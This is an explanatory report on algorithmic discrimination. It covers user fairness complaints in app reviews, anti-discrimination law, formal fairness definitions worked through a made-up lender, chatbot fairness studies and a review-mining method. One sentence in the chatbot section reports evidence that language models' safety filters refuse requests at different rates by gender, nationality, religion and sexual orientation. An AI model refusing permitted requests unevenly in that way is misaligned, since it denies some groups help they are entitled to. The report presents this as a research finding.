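# Algorithmic discrimination in software: fairness concerns raised by ordinary users

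## What algorithmic discrimination is, and what a user can see of it

Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of people by data-driven software because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age, disability or language. The software might decide who gets a loan, which job advertisements someone sees, or which profiles a dating app suggests. In *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society*, Dehal, Sharma and de Souza Santos (2023) gathered 97 papers documenting the harm, the earliest from 2009. Gender came up in 83 of them and ethnicity in 58, followed by age (20), culture (16), disability (15), sexual orientation (7) and geographical location (4).

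In app reviews, forum posts and interviews, ordinary users also raise concerns about algorithmic discrimination. A fairness complaint is a user's statement, correct or not, that a software system or the company running it treats them or others unfairly.

*Fairness Concerns in App Reviews* (Rezaei Nasab, Dashti and colleagues, 2024) includes two such complaints from the Google Play Store. One user says Android's emojis look awful and wants the same ones as iPhones. The company replied that copyright was the main reason for the difference. Another user writes that an app "targeted my race" and "banned me for no reason".

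The emoji user has the facts right, since the company agreed that Android users get different emojis, but discrimination law does not cover which phone a person owns. The banned user describes something that would be plainly illegal in Britain or the European Union if it happened that way, but cannot show that it did.

### Protected characteristics

A protected characteristic is a personal attribute, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids certain kinds of differential treatment. Which attributes count depends on where the user lives. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) lists nine in British law: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. According to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010), race includes colour, nationality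 and ethnic or national origins. The EU's main law on race, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. In the United States, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had a longer list that included genetic information, veteran status and limited proficiency in English.

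Phone brand appears on none of these lists, but language is harder to classify. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues found that missing languages were one of the most common themes, with users asking why an app doesn't support Urdu or Arabic. Although language isn't one of the nine characteristics protected by British law, most people who read only Urdu share a national or ethnic origin, so a complaint about language can indirectly be a complaint about race.

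### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of the characteristic itself. Under the Race Equality Directive, a court compares the person with someone of another origin in a comparable situation. If no such person exists, the court can ask whether the company would have treated a hypothetical one better. The British notes give the example of an employer who rejects a white applicant because he wrongly assumes from the applicant's African-sounding name that the applicant is black, which is still direct race discrimination. The same rule would presumably cover a program that wrongly guesses a person's ethnicity from their name and marks them down because of it.

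A company can discriminate directly without intending to, under both EU law, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains, and British law. It only matters whether a protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) gives the simplest test for software, which is that discrimination is direct if the decision is explicitly based on a protected characteristic.

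Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral and applies to everybody puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. It is unlawful unless the company can justify it, which under the directive requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". In one British example, a training company holds its selection exercises only on Saturdays, so an observant Jewish engineer doesn't apply. This is indirect discrimination unless the company can justify choosing Saturdays.

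Software easily produces this sort of case. Suppose the developers of a hiring model remove ethnicity from its data but leave in postcodes. In the past the employer hired few people from certain districts, where people of one ethnic group mostly live. The model learns to associate those postcodes with rejection and gives their residents lower scores, so it turns down applicants from that group more often even though ethnicity was never an input. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) uses this kind of outcome, a system that rejects a disproportionate number of applicants of one ethnicity, to illustrate a possible breach. The postcode is a proxy, a stand-in for ethnicity. If a proxy is tied closely enough to the characteristic it stands in for, as pregnancy is to sex, the case is one of direct discrimination instead.

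The law on indirect discrimination looks at effects, so it can cover discrimination that no one intended. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), when AI makes decisions, accidental indirect discrimination is likely more common than the intentional kind. American lawyers call indirect discrimination "disparate impact". Their closest term for direct discrimination is "disparate treatment", but the match is loose because intention matters more in US law.

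A moderator may have removed the banned user's account because of the user's race, which would be direct discrimination. Or an automatic check may delete accounts when it finds no human face in the profile photo, and fail more often on dark skin. Nobody would have singled the user out, so the ban would be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify the check. Or the user may have tripped a spam filter that makes mistakes about everyone equally, which would be a bad decision but not discrimination. These cases look identical to the user, because in each one the account is gone and there is a short message or none.

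A lawyer could try to present the emoji complaint as indirect discrimination by arguing that Android owners in some country come disproportionately from one ethnic group. The company would reply that it doesn't have the rights to distribute the artwork. The user didn't make this argument, and a court seems unlikely to treat a worse set of emojis as much of a disadvantage.

### What people lose

Much of the literature on algorithmic discrimination concerns people being denied goods such as loans, jobs or places in treatment programmes. Dehal and colleagues mention algorithms that restricted Black people's access to health and financial services. These losses are concrete, and in principle someone can measure them by comparing how often each group receives the good.

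Worse service is harder to define, because everyone gets the product but it works less well for some. Dehal and colleagues point to photo filters on social media that altered people's skin tones and misidentified users who were not white. These users can often see the fault on their own faces, without statistics, so this is probably the kind of harm that users are best placed to report.

Representational harm comes from how a system depicts, labels or omits a group, rather than from denied loans, jobs or services. For example, search engines can cause it by reinforcing stereotypes about women. Legal definitions of discrimination fit this harm poorly. A man and a woman who type the same words may get the same results page, so neither is treated less favourably than the other, even though the page demeans one of them. The Race Equality Directive does treat some harassment as discrimination,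 namely unwanted conduct related to racial or ethnic origin whose purpose or effect is to violate a person's dignity and create a degrading environment. It is far from obvious that a court would regard a page of search results as the company's "conduct" toward the reader.

### The model and the rest of the product

A model is the trained part of the software. It takes an input, such as a photo, a loan application or a message, and produces a score, a label or a piece of text. The system is everything the user deals with, which means the model plus the interface, prices, moderation rules, choice of languages and support staff. Users judge the whole system, because they usually can't tell which part of it caused a problem and have little reason to care.

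Rezaei Nasab and colleagues studied only apps that use AI, but several of the main complaints had little to do with AI. People objected to advertisements in subscriptions they had paid for, or asked why iPhones had a dark mode and Android phones didn't. The companies gave various causes in their replies. One told a user who had lost their account that the ban might have been a mistake and suggested logging in again. Another explained that Gujarati characters failed to appear because the phone lacked the font. A third, the only one of the three to blame a model, replied to a complaint that its chatbot had sent racist messages about an ethnic group. It attributed the messages to the nature of AI models and advised users to vote them down. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company has some interest in blaming something other than itself.

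The location of the fault hardly matters under EU law on indirect discrimination. The directive covers any neutral "provision, criterion or practice", which can be a price list as easily as a neural network. Colorado's 2024 definition was narrower because it required the *use of an AI system* to result in unlawful differential treatment or impact. An engineer who closes a complaint after finding nothing wrong with the model may well have tested the wrong thing if the cause was a moderation rule that someone wrote by hand.

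### What a user sees

A user knows their own result and may know the results of a few other people, such as friends or strangers in a forum thread. The only other evidence they normally have is what the company tells them in notices, help pages and replies, and for most of the reviews in the Rezaei Nasab study, the company told the user nothing.

Users don't see the rule that produced the result, how often each group gets the good outcome, or how often the system makes mistakes about each group. Researchers have turned the last two into formal fairness definitions, and a user can check almost none of those from a phone. Many of these systems are "black boxes" whose workings are obscure even to specialists. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* notes legal obstacles too, since trade secrets, and in the public sector state secrets,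 can keep information from people who ask for it.

A few other people's results are weak evidence of algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 30% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. If someone in the second group asks five friends of the same background who also applied, the chance that at least two were refused is about 47%. For someone in the first group, which the lender favours, the chance is about 26%. Many people in the favoured group will therefore hear of two or more refusals, while slightly more than half of those in the other group won't. The lender can detect the difference easily if it has a thousand applications from each group on file, because it will have refused 200 from the first group and 300 from the second.

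It also matters which other people's results the user knows. In another example from the British notes, an insurer charges a black woman £100, and she learns that white men pay £50. She alleges discrimination on the combination of race and sex. The insurer then shows her two more prices. A white woman also pays £100, and a black man pays £50. Race made no difference, and the whole gap comes from sex. The Act lets insurers set different premiums by sex in certain circumstances. Her suspicion was reasonable given the two prices she knew.

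Sometimes users don't know there is anything to complain about. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on equal-treatment cases, found against Meta over the way Facebook distributes job advertisements. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute found Facebook mainly showed Dutch women "typically female professions", and that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and corrected this. The institute classed this as indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. A woman using Facebook can't see the advertisements that were shown to men instead of her. Two campaigning organisations, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, brought the case.

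Companies don't always know either. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) analyses a 2023 decision by the same institute about Breeze, a Dutch dating app. Breeze had the code and data for its matching algorithm, but it only suspected that the algorithm discriminated against people with dark skin. The institute decided that this suspicion was justified.

New laws may let users see a little more. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI act in May 2026, and the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination was among the provisions removed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC. From January 2027, the replacement, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires a company to give people a plain-language description of the automated system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision about, for instance, a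 job, a home or a loan. The description will tell people something about their own case, but not how others fared.

### What counts as a fairness review

A definition that required proof of discrimination would exclude nearly everything users write, because they can see so little. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues defined the *fairness reviews* they collected very broadly. In such a review, a user expresses that the app or its owner's decisions and policies treat them differently because of some attribute. The difference need not be intentional, and the attribute can be inherent, acquired or specific to the context, such as age, language, location or gender. The definition also covers users who perceive the outcomes, decisions or policies as inconsistent, non-transparent and unreasonable. These users often don't compare themselves with anyone. One wrote that the app kept restricting their account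 every 24 hours although they had never used a bot or sent spam.

A review needs more than the word "fair" to count as a fairness review. A user whose video stopped saving at 80% called this "not so fair", and the researchers classified it as a bug. The emoji complaint does qualify, with the phone as the context-specific attribute, and so does the complaint about the racist ban. The definition therefore groups together two complaints that the law would treat very differently. That seems right for finding out what upsets people, but it means that a count of fairness reviews can't be used to estimate how much discrimination there is.

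Three research traditions deal with complaints of this kind. The first mines user feedback by running text classifiers over large numbers of app reviews or posts and sorting the results, as Rezaei Nasab and colleagues did. The second studies user-led audits, in which users test a system for unfair behaviour during ordinary use. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) introduced the idea and argued that users can catch problems that centrally organised audits miss, regardless of how much they know about the algorithm. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) examines how companies might use that ability. The third uses surveys and experiments to ask people how fair they find an algorithm's decision, sometimes compared with a human's. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviews these studies,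 some of which measure perceived fairness with a single question on a five-point scale.

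## The main fairness definitions, with a worked example

A fairness definition is a precise rule, usually mathematical, that a system must satisfy to count as fair. Researchers wrote most of the well-known ones for yes-or-no decisions such as loans, jobs and bail. Some compare how a system treats whole groups, and others how it treats individuals. These definitions can conflict, as the following example of a made-up lender shows.

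The lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 50 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The share of a group that would repay is its base rate. The lender doesn't know who will repay, so it uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those whose estimated chance is high enough.

### The four cells of a confusion table

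A confusion table sorts people by what the system decided about them and by what turned out, or would have turned out, to be true.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 40 | 10 |
| Group A, refused | 10 | 40 |
| Group B, approved | 16 | 4 |
| Group B, refused | 4 | 76 |

"Positive" means only that the lender approved the loan. An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive, and an approved applicant who would default is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative. The group definitions compare rates calculated from the number of applicants in each category.

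| Rate | How to work it out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |

The true positive rate is the same thing as recall. Statisticians often call precision the positive predictive value, or PPV.

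### Definitions that compare groups

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable outcome at the same rate:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the chance of approval for someone in group A. The lender doesn't meet this definition because it approves 50% of group A and 20% of the other group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A lender that knew who would repay would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. The made-up lender has the same approval rates, so both fail demographic parity equally, even though the first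 makes no mistakes and the made-up lender makes 28.

American employment law has a looser version, the four-fifths rule. This is a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. The lender's ratio is 20/50, or 40%, so it would fail if the rule applied to loans. It could reach 80% by approving 40 people in group B, but only 20 people in that group would repay, so at least 20 of those approved would default. It could also pass by cutting group A's approvals from 50 to 25, which would help nobody in group B.

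Because the rule uses the ratio of approval rates, it is lenient when most people are approved. If a lender approved 95% of one group and 80% of the other, the ratio would be 84% and the lender would pass, even though it refused people in the second group four times as often.

Equal opportunity holds when people who deserve the favourable outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group:

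P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

The lender meets this definition because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of approval in either group. The definition places no limit on how the lender treats people who would default.

Equalized odds adds that limit by requiring equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues introduced both definitions. The lender fails equalized odds, since 20% of the defaulters in group A get a loan and only 5% of those in group B do. It's less obvious which group is worse off. Group B is worse off if a loan benefits even people who can't repay it, but group A is worse off if such a loan ruins them.

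Predictive parity holds when, among those given the favourable prediction, the share for whom it is correct is the same in each group:

P(would repay | approved, group A) = P(would repay | approved, group B)

Predictive parity requires equal precision, and the lender passes because 80% of approved applicants repay in both groups. An approval is therefore equally good evidence of creditworthiness in either group. Some versions of predictive parity also require that the same share of refused applicants would have repaid in each group. The lender would fail these, because the share is 20% in group A (10 of 50) and 5% in group B (4 of 80).

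### Why the lender can't pass them all

The lender can't fix its false positive rates without breaking something else, and a little algebra shows why. Take a group of N people with base rate p. In that group pN people would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of them. At 80% precision, one approved person in five defaults, so there is one approved defaulter for every four approved repayers. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters for each approved repayer. The number of approved defaulters is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the group's (1 − p)N defaulters gives the false positive rate:

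FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), which depends only on the share of the group that would repay.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this equation in a slightly different form. It follows that if two groups have different base rates, a system can't satisfy both predictive parity (equal precision) and equalized odds (equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates).

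Suppose the lender tries anyway. It keeps the true positive rate at 80% in both groups and raises group B's false positive rate to 20% by approving 16 of that group's 80 defaulters instead of 4. Equalized odds now holds, but half of the 32 people approved in group B will default, compared with a fifth of those approved in group A. The lender would have reason to distrust its approvals in group B or to charge those borrowers more. The approval rates would be 50% in group A and 32% in group B, so the lender would still fail demographic parity and the four-fifths rule.

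The best-known real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both were right. Of the 6,150 defendants in the data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so predictive parity made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. "Positive" meant high risk in this case, so a false positive harmed the defendant, whereas a false positive in the lending example gets a loan.

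The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, p/(1 − p) is the same for both groups and the false positive rates match. If prediction is perfect, there are no errors to distribute. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that these are also the only exceptions for systems that give risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, under three conditions. The scores must be calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the predicted outcome. People who have the outcome must get the same average score in each group, and so must people who don't. The result applies to scores given by human loan officers as well as by models. A system that nearly meets all three conditions must have nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

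For yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity and equalized odds can sometimes both hold even when base rates differ. Suppose the lender approves the same 40 and 16 repayers but no defaulters. Both groups then have 100% precision, an 80% true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues' version excludes this case because calibration also covers refused applicants, and about 17% of those in group A would have repaid (10 of 60), compared with about 5% in group B (4 of 84). In practice, lenders that never approve a defaulter are nearly as rare as lenders that predict perfectly.

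The result shows only that someone has to choose which equality matters most for a given decision, not that fairness is impossible. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to find out which one the public prefers, with mixed results.

### Definitions that compare individuals

Group rates can match while the lender treats particular people badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed individual fairness, under which people who are alike in the respects that matter to the decision are treated alike. Formally, for every pair of people x and y:

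D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of chances that the system gives person x, such as a 90% chance of approval and a 10% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two such sets are. For a yes-or-no decision, it can be the difference between the approval chances. The lowercase d measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, are 0.1 apart based on their finances. If the lender gives one a 90% chance of approval and the other a 60% chance, the gap of 0.3 exceeds 0.1, so the lender has broken the rule.

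A sharp cutoff almost always violates individual fairness, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on either side of the line, one certain to be approved and the other certain to be rejected. Giving everyone the same 35% chance of approval satisfies the condition perfectly but is useless to the lender. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose whichever rule serves its interests best among those that satisfy the condition.

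The serious difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how different two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a measure "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public. Much of the argument about fairness then becomes an argument about which d to choose. Individual fairness produces equal approval rates only when d puts groups A and B close together as a whole. If d mostly reflects the ability to repay, the groups are far apart on average and the rates won't be equal.

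Causal discrimination, as software testers use the term, does not require a full measure of similarity. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) calls software fair with respect to a characteristic if changing only that characteristic never changes the output. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which some such change alters the output. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, describes individual fairness as a generalisation of this idea. Under individual fairness, if d is 0 for two applicants who differ only in their group, the lender has to give them the same chance.

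The confusion table can't show whether the lender discriminates causally, because two different policies could produce the approvals in it. Suppose the lender scores every applicant out of 100. If it approves everyone above 60, changing the group on an application never changes the decision, so the causal discrimination score is 0%. If it approves group A above 60 and group B only above 65, anyone who scores between 60 and 65 would get a different decision with the other group label. If 14 of the 200 applicants are in that range, the causal discrimination score is 7%.

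Galhotra and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, in which equal group rates hide discrimination. A bank lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% with the most savings in another. Both approval rates are 30%, so the bank satisfies demographic parity, but it treats applications differently by race. Their measure would detect this, since changing the race on some applications would change the decision.

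The causal discrimination score would not catch a proxy. A lender that looks only at income, and never at group, scores zero even if it approves far more people from the richer group. The hiring model that rejected people by postcode would pass for the same reason. Galhotra and colleagues prove that, across every possible application, the gap in approval rates can't exceed the causal discrimination score. But real applicants are a much smaller set, in which group and income may be correlated, so the researchers recommend also measuring discrimination among a company's actual customers, which they call apparent discrimination. They cite Amazon, whose software left minority neighbourhoods out of free same-day delivery in 2016 without explicitly considering race.

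Counterfactual fairness is an attempt to deal with proxies at the level of one person. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group B, this means:

P(approved if in group A | her data, group B) = P(approved | her data, group B)

The same must hold for every other outcome and every other group. To calculate the left side, the lender needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for what causes each fact about a person. Some inputs to those equations, such as skill, are background factors that nobody observes directly.

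Suppose employers pay people in group A $5,000 a year more than equally skilled people in group B, and the lender approves everyone who earns at least $30,000 without looking at group. A woman in group B earns $28,000, and the lender refuses her. The test for counterfactual fairness infers her skill from her salary, changes her group to A, and recomputes everything that depends on group. Her salary would be $33,000 and the lender would approve her, so the refusal was counterfactually unfair. The test for causal discrimination would leave her salary at $28,000, so it would find no discrimination.

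Removing the protected characteristic from the data doesn't guarantee this kind of fairness, and including it can help. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, drivers of a certain race tend to prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. Aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and they do have more accidents. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges drivers of that race. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference for red that comes from race, leaving the part that reflects aggression.

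Kusner and colleagues also respond to the impossibility result. Base rates may differ because the protected characteristic itself affects who repays, for example when prejudiced employers leave some people without a job. In that case, they argue, the lender shouldn't judge its decisions by who repays, and should base its predictions on things that group membership doesn't cause. The conflict between error rates and precision then becomes irrelevant, though the lender predicts repayment less accurately.

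Counterfactual fairness comes close to demographic parity, a definition that Hardt and colleagues rejected. If nothing influences both a person's group and their other data, a lender that uses only factors unaffected by group will approve both groups at the same rate, as demographic parity requires. Researchers dispute whether the two definitions are equivalent, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that they are not.

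The weak point is the causal model. If one analyst attributes the $5,000 gap to prejudice and another to different choices of occupation, they may disagree about whether the lender should be allowed to use salary, and the loan data alone probably won't settle the disagreement. Some variants let the lender use only certain effects of group membership, but somebody still has to decide which ones.

### What data each definition needs

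Unlike in the example, a real lender doesn't know all four cells, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can calculate approval rates, and it can calculate precision once its loans have been repaid or have defaulted. To calculate the true and false positive rates, it has to estimate what refused applicants would have done, perhaps from their record with other lenders or by lending to a few of them.

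| Definition | Data it needs | Could a single user have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, four-fifths rule | Decision and group for many people | No, unless the company publishes it |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | The same, plus the true outcome for everyone, including those refused | No |
| Predictive parity | Decision and group, plus the true outcome for those approved | No |
| Individual fairness | A measure of similarity, and each person's chances | In part, if the measure were public and users compared results |
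| Causal discrimination | The ability to run the system again with one characteristic changed | Sometimes |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model and the person's full data | No |

All the group definitions also require knowing who belongs to which group. Companies often don't have that information, and collecting it raises privacy and consent problems, as does collecting the large samples needed for the comparison.

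Unlike the other definitions, individual fairness and causal discrimination must hold for every pair of people or inputs, so one clear counterexample shows that a system violates them. A user could in principle find one, but two friends who get different answers from a lender know only the outcomes, not the probabilities behind them, and nobody has published an agreed measure of how similar the two friends are.

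Causal discrimination is the only definition here that users can often check directly, and only where the system lets them try again. Someone can ask a chatbot the same question under two names, or request an insurance quote with a different age, but doing this with a loan application would mean lying to a lender. The test also has to allow for chance, because some systems give different answers to identical requests. Finding no difference does not rule out discrimination through proxies.

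### Which definitions researchers use now

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, sorted 95 studies of software fairness by the measures they used. The most common was the average odds difference, in 26 studies. It is the average of two gaps between the groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. For the lender the gaps are 0 and 15 percentage points, so the average is 7.5 points. Measures of demographic parity came next with 25 studies (the lender's gap is 30 points), followed by equal opportunity with 24 (no gap). The ratio behind the four-fifths rule appeared in 13, and counterfactual fairness in only 2.

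The same lender can therefore look perfect, slightly unfair or very unfair depending on which of the three most popular measures a study reports.

Some form of group fairness appeared in 56 of the 95 studies, and individual fairness in 36. Individual fairness had no standard measure, so researchers measured it in different ways and their results are hard to compare.

Counterfactual fairness is discussed much more than it is used. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) examined 45 literature reviews from software engineering, and 21 of them covered causal or counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity each appeared in more than half of the reviews, while predictive parity appeared in only 12. Few studies apply counterfactual fairness, most likely because it requires a causal model, whereas a group rate can be computed from a table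 of decisions.

Convenience probably shapes the rest of the ranking too. Of Nepomuceno and Petrillo's 95 studies, 48 used a dataset of American census incomes and 37 used one about German credit applicants. Both are ready-made tables that record a yes-or-no outcome for everyone, so researchers can calculate error rates that a working lender could not. That equalized odds is popular in research is therefore weak evidence that companies could use it on their own products.

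### Chatbots and other systems that make no decision

A chatbot that writes a story or suggests a career doesn't approve or refuse anyone. There is usually no correct answer to compare its output with, so there are no true or false positives. Researchers have adapted the fairness definitions in several ways, depending on whether they are concerned about the person using the system or the people it depicts.

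The usual way to test fairness to the user is a form of causal discrimination test. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took real requests to ChatGPT and generated new responses as if the user had a different first name. A second language model then judged whether the pair of responses reinforced a harmful stereotype. One request used the abbreviation ECE, which can refer to a field of education or of engineering. Responding about education to a woman and about engineering to a man would count as a stereotype.

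ChatGPT's responses vary even when the name stays the same, so some of these pairs arise by chance. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes, in which the man gets the education answer. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, to write a story. They found no significant differences in response quality. Differences this rare can be real across hundreds of millions of users without any one user noticing them.

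Eloundou and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, but it lacks the causal model that Kusner and colleagues require. Changing the name at the top of the conversation doesn't change the person's writing style or questions, which may also affect the response. The automated judge also agreed with human raters less on race than on gender, so its findings on race deserve less confidence.

*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) proposes a related definition that compares whole batches of text instead of single pairs. The researcher generates many responses for each group on the same topic, measures the difference between the two batches, and requires the expected difference to stay below some tolerance. This handles randomness better, but someone still has to choose the tolerance and how to measure the difference between texts.

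For the people depicted, the nearest equivalent of demographic parity is counting how often each group appears. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Whether that is unfair depends on the target, which could be women's share of American chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%), or an equal split between two categories (50%). An invented character has no true sex that the model could get wrong, so none of the standard definitions determines which target is right.

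Zheng and colleagues argue for using the population figure as the target when a prompt names only a job and a place. They think reproducing the workforce figure should require justification because it partly reflects past barriers to promotion. They accept that it would be the right target for simulating the actual workforce, and that others may defend different targets. The choice of target has a large effect on the scores. Across 51,840 generated characters, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the population. When the researchers rescored the same characters against an equal split between categories, the typical score for a given job and country changed by about 0.3.

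Results also depend on how the researcher words the request. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on texts about Christian and Muslim men and women. They counted how often stereotyped words appeared and set 5% as the limit. The model exceeded the limit for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none when it wrote a human resources memo. An auditor who tried only one kind of prompt could therefore conclude that the model passes or that it fails, depending on the prompt.

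*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can satisfy the standard definitions, even on a single measure, because it serves too many groups and purposes with different requirements. That seems right for the model as a whole, but people can still check a particular use. If a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loans, we can count its decisions and apply every definition in this section.

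The older definitions also work for refusals. A chatbot either answers a request or declines it, so a researcher can compare how often it declines for each group, as with loan approvals. Vladimirova and colleagues cite evidence that language models' safety filters refuse at different rates depending on gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. Many audits discard refusals as missing data, so they don't measure these differences.

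## Finding the fairness complaints in millions of reviews

Fairness complaints are hard to find because most app reviews praise the app, report a bug or ask for a feature. Tjikhoeri, Olson and Guzmán (2024), in *The Best Ends by the Best Means*, drew 50 reviews at random from ten popular apps, including TikTok, Uber and Zoom, and only one raised an ethical concern of any kind. At that rate, a researcher who wanted a thousand fairness complaints would have to read at least 50,000 reviews.

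Researchers therefore train software to do most of the searching. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues made the first large attempt to find fairness complaints this way, and some of their early choices limited which ones they could find later.

### Choosing the apps and reviews

The team started from two existing lists of Android apps that contain AI software, one with 211 apps and the other with 56,682. Each app on the longer list used at least one of 33 AI frameworks, which are code libraries for adding machine learning to a program. The team removed duplicates and every app with fewer than 10,000 reviews. That left 108 apps in 23 categories, the largest being photography (15 apps) and productivity (13).

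The team collected every review for apps with up to 500,000 reviews. For apps with more, it took the 500,000 that Google Play ranked as most relevant. This produced 17,968,298 reviews. The team then dropped reviews that were shorter than four words or not in English, which left 9,475,506.

The language filter matters particularly for this subject because it removes some of the clearest complaints about language, such as a request for Urdu support written in Urdu. Most research of this kind has the same gap. *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews* (Sorathiya and Ginde, 2026) surveyed 37 studies and found only four that looked at reviews in languages other than English.

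### Searching by keyword

The team used keywords to find examples of fairness complaints for training a classifier. It began with three seed words, "fair", "discrimination" and "bias", which matched 30,019 reviews. It then ran those reviews through KeyBERT, a tool that uses a language model to pick out the words that best represent a text. Running all nine million reviews through KeyBERT had produced too many irrelevant suggestions.

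KeyBERT suggested 210 words and phrases, including the original three. Two of the researchers cut these to 42 by removing duplicates, very rare words, and phrases such as "fair policy" that a single word already covered. They then read a sample of 20 reviews for each keyword, 805 in all after removing repeats. Half of the keywords, including "suspend", added nothing. The remaining 21 matched 46,700 reviews, or about one in 200.

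KeyBERT processed only reviews that already contained a seed word, so it could suggest only words that people use alongside the seed words. This approach may miss a user who asks why iPhone owners get a feature first but never writes "unfair" or anything like it.

### Deciding what counts

After reading a range of legal, academic and government definitions of fairness, the two researchers labelled the 805 reviews separately. They disagreed about 126 of them, almost one in six, which the team attributed mainly to different understandings of fairness. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.69. The researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion, classifying 404 reviews as about fairness and 401 as not.

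The team wrote its own broad definition of a fairness review only after this round. It then drew 45 keyword matches from each of the 40 apps that had at least that many. Five people labelled these 1,800 reviews, with two reading each review and a third deciding when they disagreed. The pairs disagreed on 227 reviews, about one in eight, and kappa rose to 0.75. Together, the two rounds produced 1,132 fairness reviews and 1,473 others.

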